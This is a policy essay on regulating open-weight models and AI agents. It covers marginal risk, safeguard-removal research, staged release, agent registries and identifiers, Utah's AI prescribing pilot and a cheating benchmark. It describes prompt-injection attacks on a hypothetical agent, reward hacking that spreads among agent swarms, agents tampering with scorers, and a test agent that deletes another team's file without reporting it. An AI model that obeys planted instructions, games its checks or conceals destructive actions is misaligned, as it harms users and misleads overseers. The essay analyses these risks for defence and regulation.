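A hospital that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company. The banks and law firms that objected to Anthropic keeping their requests for 30 days could have avoided the problem by doing the same. They would also have kept working through June 2026, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5. These users value having a model that nobody else can switch off, but that also worries regulators.

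Open weights also help smaller companies compete, because adapting a strong model costs a fraction of what training one does. These companies can serve languages and professions that large developers neglect. The economic evidence is thin, however. Özcan and colleagues count more than 200,000 text-generation models on the hosting site Hugging Face in mid-2025, but concede that few studies have measured what advanced open models contribute to the economy. They rely instead on research about open-source software and open science, which may not be a good guide to the effects of open models.

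Security teams also benefit from open models, which they can run on their own network, adapt to their systems and use without first applying to a program such as Anthropic's.

Many of these benefits don't require the newest model. A hospital can summarize records with a year-old model, and researchers can learn a lot from one well behind the frontier. A rule that delays only the most capable open releases would therefore sacrifice much less of the benefit than one that delays them all. Security teams would lose the most, because they need tools about as good as the attackers'.

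### An illustration: how long a flaw stays usable

A simple formula shows why the ability to withdraw a model matters:

expected harm = chance of a serious flaw × harm per month × months the flaw stays usable.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that Heron can write working attacks on hospital software and that its developer's tests missed this ability. If so, attackers would use it to cause 50 units of harm a month. These numbers and the unit of harm are invented.

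If Larkspur only hosts Heron, it notices and fixes the problem in half a month, so the expected harm is 0.02 × 50 × 0.5 = 0.5 units. If it publishes the weights, Heron remains useful to attackers until hospitals repair their software. If that takes six months, the expected harm is 0.02 × 50 × 6 = 6 units.

To bring the open release down to 0.5 units, Larkspur would have to cut the chance of the flaw from 2% to about 0.17% before publishing. This is the basic argument for reviewing open releases more strictly.

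The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Case | Chance of flaw | Added harm per month | Months | Added expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 2% | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Open weights | 2% | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| Open weights, where removing the safeguards exposes more dangers | 10% | 50 | 6 | 30 |
| Open weights, where someone else publishes an equally dangerous model three months later | 2% | 50 | 3 | 3 |
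| Open weights, where an existing open model already gives attackers 90% of the help | 2% | 5 | 6 | 0.6 |

The chance of a flaw also depends on how a company releases the model (third row). A release does less damage if attackers already have something similar or soon will (last two rows).

Benefits to defenders also change the comparison. If open weights help hospitals repair their software in three months instead of six, the expected harm falls from 6 units to 3. Security teams may also use Heron to find unrelated problems, which would help them whether or not Heron has the flaw. In the original case, publishing the weights adds 5.5 units of expected harm compared with hosting. An extra benefit of about 0.9 units a month for six months would offset that.

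Regulators won't know any of these numbers precisely. Averages are also a poor guide if the worst case is a pandemic, because no number of repaired hospital systems would make up for it. The formula is more useful for finding out what two people disagree about. One may think a flaw is unlikely, while the other thinks attackers already have an equally good model.

### Marginal risk and the shrinking gap

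A release's marginal risk is the extra risk it adds compared with what people could already do. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, used marginal risk as its main test in *Recommendations*, part of a 2024 report. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions in the future. It advised the government to monitor specific risks and act if they substantially outweighed the benefits.

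NTIA also wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway," its term for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Policymakers can use closed models to anticipate what open ones will be able to do. Restrictions work best before any open model has the ability, because it may be impossible to remove that model from circulation once it is released.

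The gap between open and closed models is now short. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gave a longer gap on October 16. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. These estimates use different tests, so comparing them doesn't give an exact rate of change.

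If Epoch AI's figure is right, the best open models of mid-October are roughly as good at hacking as the best closed models were in March or April. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in early April because of its hacking ability. The estimate is too rough to show that an open model has matched Mythos Preview, but defenders who got early access probably had a head start of months rather than years. Three or even seven months is very little time to pass a law, so a government that wants to restrict a particular ability in open models needs the legal power before the ability appears.

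Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much review an open release needs. A model that exceeds the best closed ones should get the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them should go through standardized tests, and one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. This would spare most open models a heavy process. Tse and colleagues also set fixed red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats and other dangers, and would suspend any release that crosses one, because a model can be well below a fast-moving frontier and still be dangerous.

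Another weakness of comparing each model only with the last one is that small increases in risk can accumulate. Suppose every new open model makes attackers 5% more effective than the one before. Each developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as small, but after ten releases attackers are 63% more effective (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A regulator could prevent this by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the models available when the law took effect.

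The risk of releasing an open model should be judged against what attackers could otherwise get. Developers sometimes compare it instead with a more capable hosted model, which can make the open model look harmless. But attackers can't necessarily use the hosted model's full abilities, because its provider filters requests and closes accounts.

### Exemption, partial exemption or stricter review

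Governments and researchers have taken three positions on whether open models should face lighter or heavier rules.

The White House apparently chose an exemption for open-weight models. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its open model Kimi K3, the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open weights. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) describes an open letter that the chipmaker Nvidia organized against the idea. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late. Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, did not sign.

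On August 5, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the new vetting framework would exempt open models entirely. They cited three unnamed people familiar with the unpublished policy. The framework would focus on top American products such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Open models were less capable, and the administration wanted to avoid rules so heavy that the United States would lose the technology race to China.

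There is a reasonable case for exempting open models from review. If the government has only a few testers, it makes sense to start with the most capable models, and tests of closed models show what open ones will probably do some months later. But knowing that a dangerous open model is coming doesn't stop anyone from publishing it. And if the exemption applied regardless of capability, the developer Larkspur would have to submit its model Heron for review before selling API access, which it can withdraw, but could skip the review by publishing the weights, which it can't withdraw. An exemption that ended at a certain level of capability would avoid this.

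The EU's AI Act partly exempts open models from its requirements for general-purpose models. Under Article 53, companies that provide general-purpose models have four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The first two don't apply to models released under a free and open-source license. The license must let people use, modify and share the model, and the weights and basic information about the model's architecture and use must be public.

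In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission excluded from the exemption models whose terms allow only research or noncommercial use, and models that providers charge for. Models with systemic risk are also excluded. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), an early version of the EU's guide to complying with these rules, also excludes models with systemic risk in its section on transparency. Heron is over the Act's compute threshold, so Larkspur would have to meet all the requirements that apply to a closed provider.

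The EU approach therefore relieves small open models of paperwork and treats large open models like closed ones. This is sensible for small models, since people who build on an open model can inspect much of it themselves. For large models, the same duties give less protection when the weights are open, because Larkspur can report incidents it hears about but won't have logs to search. Özcan and colleagues note that the final Code of Practice accounts for this by encouraging open developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users. Under the Code's marginal-risk rule, a developer doesn't have to follow the Code's security measures for a model that is less capable than one the public can already download.

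McKernon and colleagues argue for the third position, stricter review. They think regulators will need to verify open models before deployment "and to higher standards," because nobody can cut off access to downloaded copies if a danger appears later. They present the opposing arguments and acknowledge that experts disagree, but warn that the EU's exemption may become more dangerous as models improve. That criticism seems too strong, since the most capable open models don't get the exemption. It applies better to a model that turns out to be dangerous despite using little compute, although the Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk.

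The proposed registry would only record how open each model is. A developer would state the terms of use and whether users can get the weights, the training data, the source code or any component separately. Models in the same family would have to have the same open-source status, so Larkspur couldn't add the downloadable version of Heron to its entry for the hosted version.

### Could a safety law end open release?

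Opponents of stricter rules worry that a law could end open release without banning it. The strongest current example is the draft SAFE AI Act, which includes government safety standards. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

The effect on open weights would depend heavily on the standards. No open model could meet a standard that required the developer to be able to stop the model after release, but many could meet one that required the model to lack certain dangerous abilities even without safeguards. The government would presumably have to write these standards during the draft's 18-month delay, so it is too early to conclude that the draft would end open release.

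Liability may be a bigger threat than the standards. Suppose a stranger retrains Heron as a hacking tool, and the tool attacks a company the stranger never meant to target. If Larkspur is liable for the damage, it faces claims over copies it can't monitor or fix, perhaps for many years. A large company might accept that risk, but a university or a startup probably couldn't get insurance. Congress could limit the risk by making developers liable for dangers they should have found before release, and people who modify a model liable for the dangers they add.

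NTIA described possible restrictions ranging from keeping a model off the market completely to allowing public access only through a host, and wrote that such measures should require "significant evidence of risk." A law could meet this condition by placing the heaviest duties only on open models that would give attackers an ability they don't already have.

### Testing an altered model

A regulator can test a hosted model in the form customers will use, but people can alter a model once they have downloaded its weights, so the regulator also has to test versions that don't exist yet. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers simulate what a well-resourced attacker would do to the weights and then measure the altered model's abilities. Asking the original model questions gives only a lower limit on the danger, so independent auditors also need access to the weights.

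*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind that OpenAI ran before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. The researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats, which it carried out while browsing the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a test system to find a hidden piece of text.

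The altered model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The design is a good template for a legal duty because it combines a worst-case test with a comparison to models already available. The comparison with other open models is the better evidence on marginal risk, because of the filters on hosted models discussed earlier. The test's main weakness is that it covers only the tools and training methods OpenAI had in 2025, while people can still download gpt-oss years later and use it with better ones. OpenAI also tested its own product, so a regulator would want outsiders to repeat at least part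 of the work.

Testers can't safely rely on a smaller version of a model to judge the largest one. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards. They measured dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking, and how often the models refused harmful requests. The difference between the protected and unprotected versions grew with size, because smaller models contain less dangerous knowledge for users to extract once the safeguards are gone.

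### Can safeguards survive further training?

If safeguards couldn't be removed, open models would need much less special treatment, but most methods of preventing removal have failed so far. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight ways of making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge against 11 kinds of attack. Some attacks used only prompts, and others changed the model itself. Further training undid the best unlearning methods within 16 steps, a tiny amount compared with the original training.

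Another promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about dual-use biology filtered out. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1% and didn't noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

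This is the best evidence that a developer can make an open model safer in a way that lasts. But the models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them in a prompt, so a filtered model connected to a search tool may be less safe than it looks. Heron is also nearly 60 times larger than the models in the experiment, and a larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge. The method probably suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out papers about dangerous pathogens, but much of what makes a model good at attacking software also makes it good at writing and repairing it.

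Other approaches are at an earlier stage. Tse and colleagues describe research on storing selected abilities in separate modules, which a developer could leave out of the published weights. This has worked only at small scale. Encryption could in principle let people run or modify a model only with authorization, but nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model. It would also remove some of the freedom that people want from open weights. In 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Casper and colleagues, still listed durable safeguards as an unsolved problem.

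Durability tests can mislead, because a safeguard may resist the attacks its inventors tried but fail against slightly different ones. For now, a regulator should assume that somebody will remove a model's safeguards, and judge the release by what the model can do without them. A developer that claims its safeguards will hold could give independent testers a fixed budget and several weeks to try to remove them. Filtering training data would still count in a developer's favor under this rule, because it reduces what the model can do without safeguards.

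### Staged release and documentation

A developer can release a model in stages and publish the weights last. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, staged the release of its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk that it could be used for harm as well as good. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then broadened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

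This order gives defenders a head start and lets the developer learn from real use while it can still withhold the weights. Larkspur plans to do this with Heron, offering three months of API access before it publishes the weights. The API stage is much more useful if Larkspur decides beforehand which findings would stop publication. For example, it could commit to postponing the download if testers found that Heron gave novices substantial help with a pathogen. Without such a commitment, the API stage may only delay a release that Larkspur has already decided on.

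Three months without incident are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because API customers use Heron with its filters on. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests whenever they change the release mode. Larkspur would therefore need to repeat those tests on Heron before June, even if it hasn't changed any of the model's parameters since March.

A developer could also give some users the weights before everyone else. It might let approved universities download a model for safety research, which would preserve some of the scientific benefit. But a single leak would make the weights public, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, so the developer should treat this limited release as risking full publication.

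Documentation matters more for an open model because others will run it without the developer's help. Larkspur should publish Heron's known weaknesses, its test results with and without safeguards, and instructions for adding filters. It could also release a filter with the weights. An attacker wouldn't use it, but a small company that wants a safe product probably would. Some test results are too useful to attackers to publish in full, so Larkspur could give those to the regulator and publish a summary.

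Put together, a filing for an open release might contain the following:

| Duty | Evidence the regulator should get | What would justify a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Test altered versions | Results from outside testers with access to the weights, and their budget | An altered model crosses a fixed danger line |
| Compare with available models | The same tests on the best open models and on the baseline models | The release gives attackers substantial new help |
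| Stage the release | Results from vetted users and the API, and the criteria for publishing | The developer hasn't met its own criteria |
| Document the model | Draft documentation, filters and a private annex for sensitive results | Users wouldn't learn about a serious known weakness |

Most open-weight models could skip nearly all of the registration and licensing requirements. A university that publishes a small model for translating Welsh would need at most a short form showing that its model is far below the danger thresholds. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, so a single rule for all open-weight models would make little sense.

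### What national rules achieve when the leading open models are Chinese

If the United States held back Ergo for two months of tests, attackers could still use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months ahead of Ergo by Raschka's measure. The delay would prevent little harm unless Ergo was better at something particularly dangerous, and it would give companies that want an open model another reason to choose a Chinese one. The same review would achieve much more if an American developer planned to publish a model better than any open model in the world. This is another reason to base the strictest duties on marginal risk.

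A government can apply its rules to foreign models, but it can't enforce them as easily. The EU's AI Act covers developers who put a model on the European market, wherever they are based, and a regulator can put pressure on them through their local assets and hosts. It can't do much about a person who has already downloaded the file, or about an attacker in another country. NTIA concluded in 2024 that how well restrictions on weights work depends largely on international agreement.

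No such agreement exists. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. The declaration from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which had 64 signatories, endorsed open-source AI but didn't address the special problems of advanced models. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it.

China's decisions may therefore matter more for open weights than any American or European law. Hogue-Spears writes that in the summer of 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. He expects Beijing would favor monitored APIs over downloads if a Chinese company built a model as capable as Mythos. But he calls open release the hardest decision, because open weights have been China's most successful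 way of spreading its AI abroad, especially in poorer countries.

The talks had not ended open release by early December. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights in August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open models on December 3. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, isn't one of the companies Hogue-Spears lists. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, the gap between open and closed models would widen, perhaps toward the six months that separate Ergo from the closed frontier, but people would still have the Chinese models already on their computers.

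Governments that can't prevent a foreign release can still prepare for it. The lag between closed and downloadable models gives them a rough idea of how long they have after a closed model shows a dangerous ability before a downloadable one matches it. They can use that time to repair critical software, using the closed model itself if its developer allows it. For biological threats, they can require companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. That check, unlike a rule on publishing weights, works the same way whether the customer got help from Heron, Kimi or no AI.

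## Agents that act for users

Suppose Larkspur turns Heron, its hosted model, into an assistant called Porter that can use people's email accounts and payment cards. Heron's entry in a model register would hardly change. It would still list 400 billion parameters, the same training data and test results, and hosting on Larkspur's own servers. The entry would contain nothing about Porter's access to email accounts and cards, which is now the main source of risk.

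### One model, two jobs

A user asks Heron to find cheap flights to Lisbon. If Heron gets a date wrong, she will probably notice before paying. She then tells Porter to book a flight for under $300 and email the details to her sister. Porter searches, chooses a flight, enters the card number and sends the email. A wrong date can now cost her up to $300, and the email may reach the wrong person.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, separates two properties of an agent that can vary while the model stays the same. Its "action-space" is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people supervise it. An agent that can only read a database can't damage it, while one that controls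 a web browser can do nearly anything a person can do there, including things nobody gave it a specific tool for.

Porter also reads text written by strangers. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in an email or on a web page, and the agent may follow it. A chatbot that follows the instruction gives a bad answer, but Porter might forward the user's tax return. If Porter stores information between tasks, a planted instruction could also affect a purchase weeks later.

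The number of agents matters too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The experiments measured reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Most agents that rarely cheated alone did cheat after seeing a teammate do it, and the share rose to 94% when they saw the teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A regulator that tested each agent alone would have missed most of this cheating.

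For Porter, a regulator would newly need to know:

- which tools it has, and whether each can only read information or also change it
- whose accounts it uses, and how much it can spend
- what it remembers between tasks, and how a user can delete it
- whether it can start other agents or take instructions from them
- which actions wait for a person's approval, and what happens if nobody answers
- how often planted instructions succeed against it
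- who can stop it, and what then happens to a half-finished purchase

Larkspur could change most of these in an afternoon without modifying Heron's weights. If a law required a new filing only after a substantial modification of the model, Larkspur would therefore not have to file when Porter got access to bank accounts.

### What should a government register?

A government could register the model, the agent product, each high-risk use of it, or each running agent. The numbers below are for one consumer service with about 10 million users.

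| Unit | What the regulator learns | Filings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | How the developer trained it, and what it can do in general | One, which may serve many products | No information on tools, permissions or supervision |
| Agent product | Tools, the widest permissions a user can grant, approvals, shutdown | One | Misses agents that people build for themselves |
| High-risk use | Evidence that the agent can do a particular job, such as prescribing | A handful | A general agent can drift into a use that nobody registered |
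| Running agent | Which agent acted, and for whom | Millions | Officials couldn't read the entries, and the register would expose users' private lives |

If each of the 10 million accounts needed its own filing and an official spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 833,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 460 people.

Registering every running agent would be harder still. If 10 million users each give the agent five tasks a day, and each task counts as a new running agent, the register gains 50 million entries a day, or about 580 a second. Computers could file that many entries automatically, but the government would then hold a log of when those people used their agents and perhaps what they asked for. Hardly any of it would concern a crime or an accident.

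Registering the product is much more practical. Larkspur would file once for Porter and update the filing when it added a tool or widened a permission. Since one user may connect only a calendar and another a bank account, the filing should describe the widest permissions available as well as the default ones. The law could require registration only for products with many users or with dangerous permissions, such as moving money. Companies that build agents for their own staff could list them in an internal catalog that the regulator can inspect, instead of registering them.

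Product registration is hard to apply to open-source software. IMDA's guidance includes a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal assistants that people use through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. Someone can install it on a home computer and connect it to a model of their choice. Making each hobbyist register would be absurd, and the volunteers who write the code don't know what permissions each hobbyist grants the assistant.

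Registering or licensing high-risk uses would cover some of what product registration misses, because a person who wants to prescribe drugs or approve loans with a home-built agent would need permission like anyone else. But a general agent can be put to a high-risk use without anyone having planned it. For example, a shop owner might ask Porter to sort job applications. Larkspur would have to block such requests, or get permission for them and meet the conditions.

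Regulators should probably require a filing for each widely used agent product and separate permission for a short list of high-risk uses. Each running agent would still need an identifier, but the company that operates it could keep the list of identifiers.

### How identifiers would help an investigation

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes an agent identifier as a marker on selected outputs, such as purchases, to show certain people that an agent was involved. A unique identifier could link the action to the agent's user, developer and deployer, and could carry an "agent card" with further information about the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) applies identifiers to each "instance," a particular running copy of a system, because a user's account doesn't distinguish between several agents working for the same person.

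Suppose an online shop gets 400 orders in an hour for the same $900 phone, all placed by Porter and going to one warehouse. The shop can see the internet addresses the orders came from, but they all belong to Larkspur's data center. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) says that internet addresses may not reliably identify an instance, and that access tokens can also help with attribution.

If each order carries an identifier, the shop can send all 400 identifiers to Larkspur. Larkspur looks them up in its logs and finds that the agents worked for 400 different people, none of whom had asked for a phone, and that all the agents had read the same coupon page that morning. An attacker had planted an instruction on that page. Larkspur can stop the agents that read it and leave the rest running, while the shop cancels the orders. The finding also affects who pays, since the users did nothing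 wrong.

The identifiers connect the shop's records to Larkspur's, but they help reveal the cause only if Larkspur kept a log of what each agent had read. A register of agent products would have added less in this case. The shop could have used it to find out whom to call, and investigators could have used it to find out what spending limit Larkspur had promised.

Several proposals combine identifiers with a registry. *MAGIQ* (2026) describes a design in which a user names an agent and combines that name with a username to form a unique ID. The user also submits the agent's device, internet address and port, along with cryptographic credentials. The provider checks that the ID and address are unique and that the signatures are valid, then stores and signs the entry. Other agents can later verify the agent's identity. This process establishes who registered the agent and where it runs, but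 not whether it is safe.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarizes a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for a registry of agents modeled on corporate law. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would record its function, responsible deployer, data permissions and degree of autonomy, and would offer legal protections in return. These protections might attract companies that would otherwise not register, though a legislature would have to avoid rewarding a company merely for completing a form.

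*Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could steal agents' identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. Someone who runs an agent on downloaded weights can leave the identifier out, and an agent that works through an ordinary browser may look like a person. Shops and banks could refuse agents that don't identify themselves, but this would give operators another reason to pass their agents off as human.

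The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether these schemes would work at scale. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) finds that ways to register and discover agents are becoming mainstream, but enforcement of rules remains disjointed.

### Official rules and guidance

Singapore has some of the most practical guidance. IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on May 20, 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It advises organizations to give each agent a unique identity, link that identity to a responsible user or department, and keep all identities and permissions in one central system. The organization keeps this register, not the government. IMDA also advises against letting users give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The framework is voluntary, so ignoring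 it is not in itself illegal.

China may go further. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three agencies issued a policy document on agents on May 8, 2026. According to the translation accompanying Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the agencies propose exploring registration platforms that would give agents digital identities and hold information about their developers, deployment methods and certifications. They also want clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorization, and decisions the agent may make alone.

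The Chinese document also varies the controls by use. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators would decide which uses to permit and could require filings, tests and recalls. For entertainment and office agents, they would rely mostly on self-assessment, reporting and the rules of the platforms that distribute the agents. This division is sensible, but an office agent that can read a company's email and pay its invoices isn't obviously low-risk. The document sets a direction for later rules and leaves most details open.

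The EU has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models both apply to them. Transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content. High-risk agents must meet more requirements from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also be decisive in the Commission's assessment of whether it poses systemic risk. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

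The AI Act also has a registry of high-risk systems, which covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that agents outside that annex, probably the majority, don't have to be registered. Porter, an assistant that books flights, would most likely be one of them. The registry also does nothing to ensure that an agent behaves as its entry describes.

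The US federal bills discussed earlier mainly cover models and their developers, although the liability rule in the draft SAFE AI Act could also apply to what an agent does. In technical advice relevant to agents, NIST, the federal standards agency, warns that evaluators increasingly need to check their tasks for loopholes, because a model may have learned during training to exploit them. The most direct American example of an AI system being permitted to act is in Utah.

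### Duties that suit an agent

Larkspur should first declare Porter's permissions and enforce them outside the model. A payment service that rejects any charge above $200 is much stronger protection than telling Porter not to spend more than that, because a planted instruction may override what Porter was told. IMDA likewise prefers blocking an agent's access to a tool to prompting the agent not to use it. Larkspur should also limit total spending, because an agent that can spend $49 at a time without approval can still spend $980 in 20 purchases.

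The tests should use Porter's real tools, or close copies of them. Testers would set up inboxes with planted instructions, shops with misleading prices and accounts with expired permissions. They should attempt forbidden actions to see whether the controls work. If Porter can start other agents, they also need to test the agents as a group.

An agent should get a person's approval before taking some actions. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments, deletions and messages to others, and for unusual behavior. But if an assistant asks about everything, its user gets used to clicking "yes." IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. If users approve 99.9% of Porter's requests within a second, the approval step probably provides very little protection.

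In a case study for IMDA, Dayos, a company that automates office work, describes how it decides which IT requests its agent can handle without approval. It scores each kind of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos is perhaps too optimistic in treating access requests as fully reversible. If the agent gives an attacker access, the company can revoke it but can't get back the files the attacker copied.

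Besides its conversations, an agent's activity records have to show each tool it used, the permission it relied on, any approval it got and what it had read just before acting, because an investigator needs this information. These records would contain other people's emails and purchases, so the limits on retention and staff access discussed for hosted models matter even more here.

Switching off Heron, the model behind Porter, doesn't fully shut the agent down, because Porter may have scheduled an email for tomorrow, started a second agent or left a hotel booking half paid. A working shutdown revokes Porter's access to accounts, cancels its scheduled work, stops any agents it started and gives the user a list of unfinished transactions. Users need a button that does this for their own agent, and Larkspur, which operates Porter, needs one that does it for all users' agents. If an agent runs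 on downloaded weights, the email provider or bank may be the only company able to cut it off.

Finally, the filing should name one company or person responsible for the agent. For Porter this is Larkspur, which developed and deployed it. When different companies supply the model and the agent, the law also has to divide the duties between them.

### Utah's permission for one use

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot that lets Nolla Health's AI platform write first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The platform can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The pilot lasts one year, according to Sunil (2026) in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. It is one of three new pilots in the state. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026)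 lists the others, which are for prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

Physician review loosens as the number of patients grows:

| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it is issued |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterward |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

This is close to a license for a single high-risk use. The state needs to know whether this system can choose an acne cream, not whether the underlying model is safe in general, and a dermatologist can judge that by looking at the cases. The short list of treatments limits what the system can do, while each stage gives it more autonomy. Reviewing decisions afterward is also reasonable for most topical treatments, because a patient who develops a rash can usually stop using the cream.

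The patient counts provide less evidence than they may seem to. If the AI made a serious mistake in 1% of cases, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If it made one in every 1,000 cases, the chance of seeing none in 500 patients would be 61%. That may be acceptable for acne, but a state that used the same numbers for heart drugs or opioids would be taking a much larger risk. The stages should also depend on results. If physicians changed ten of the first 100 prescriptions, a physician should still check the 101st patient's prescription beforehand.

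It is unclear which model Nolla uses. This matters because the pilot's stages are based on the number of patients, not the software version. If Nolla switched models after the 500th patient and the pilot's terms didn't address this, physicians would check only a weekly sample from a system with no track record. A permit for one use should name the model version and require the company to report any change in advance. A minor update could require a new set of test cases, while a new model would restart the patient count.

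A state can't realistically run a separate pilot for everything an assistant like Porter can do, such as booking flights, answering invitations and buying shoes. It can supervise acne prescriptions because that task is narrow and physicians agree reasonably well on what a good answer looks like.

### What Gray Swan's cheating test can tell a licensing body

A general assistant needs a broader test. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models.

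The differences are very large. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) gives these results:

| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
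| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The same thing could easily happen in a real office.

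A licensing body could use such results for screening. If a developer wanted to build a payment agent on a model that cheats in half of its runs, it should have to explain why its controls would be enough. The tracker also gives the regulator evidence that doesn't come from the developer, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A regulator that relied on its scores would want to know which developers are its customers.

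The scores are too imprecise for a strict pass mark. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so a 5% limit would fall within it. Even a very low rate can mean many incidents. If Porter ran 10 million tasks a day and cheated in 0.8% of them, it would cheat in 80,000 tasks a day, although booking a flight probably offers fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do.

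Rare disasters are harder to rule out. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if an event never happens in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. To show that Porter empties a bank account in fewer than one task in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs in which it never does so. The test tasks would also have to resemble the tasks users give it.

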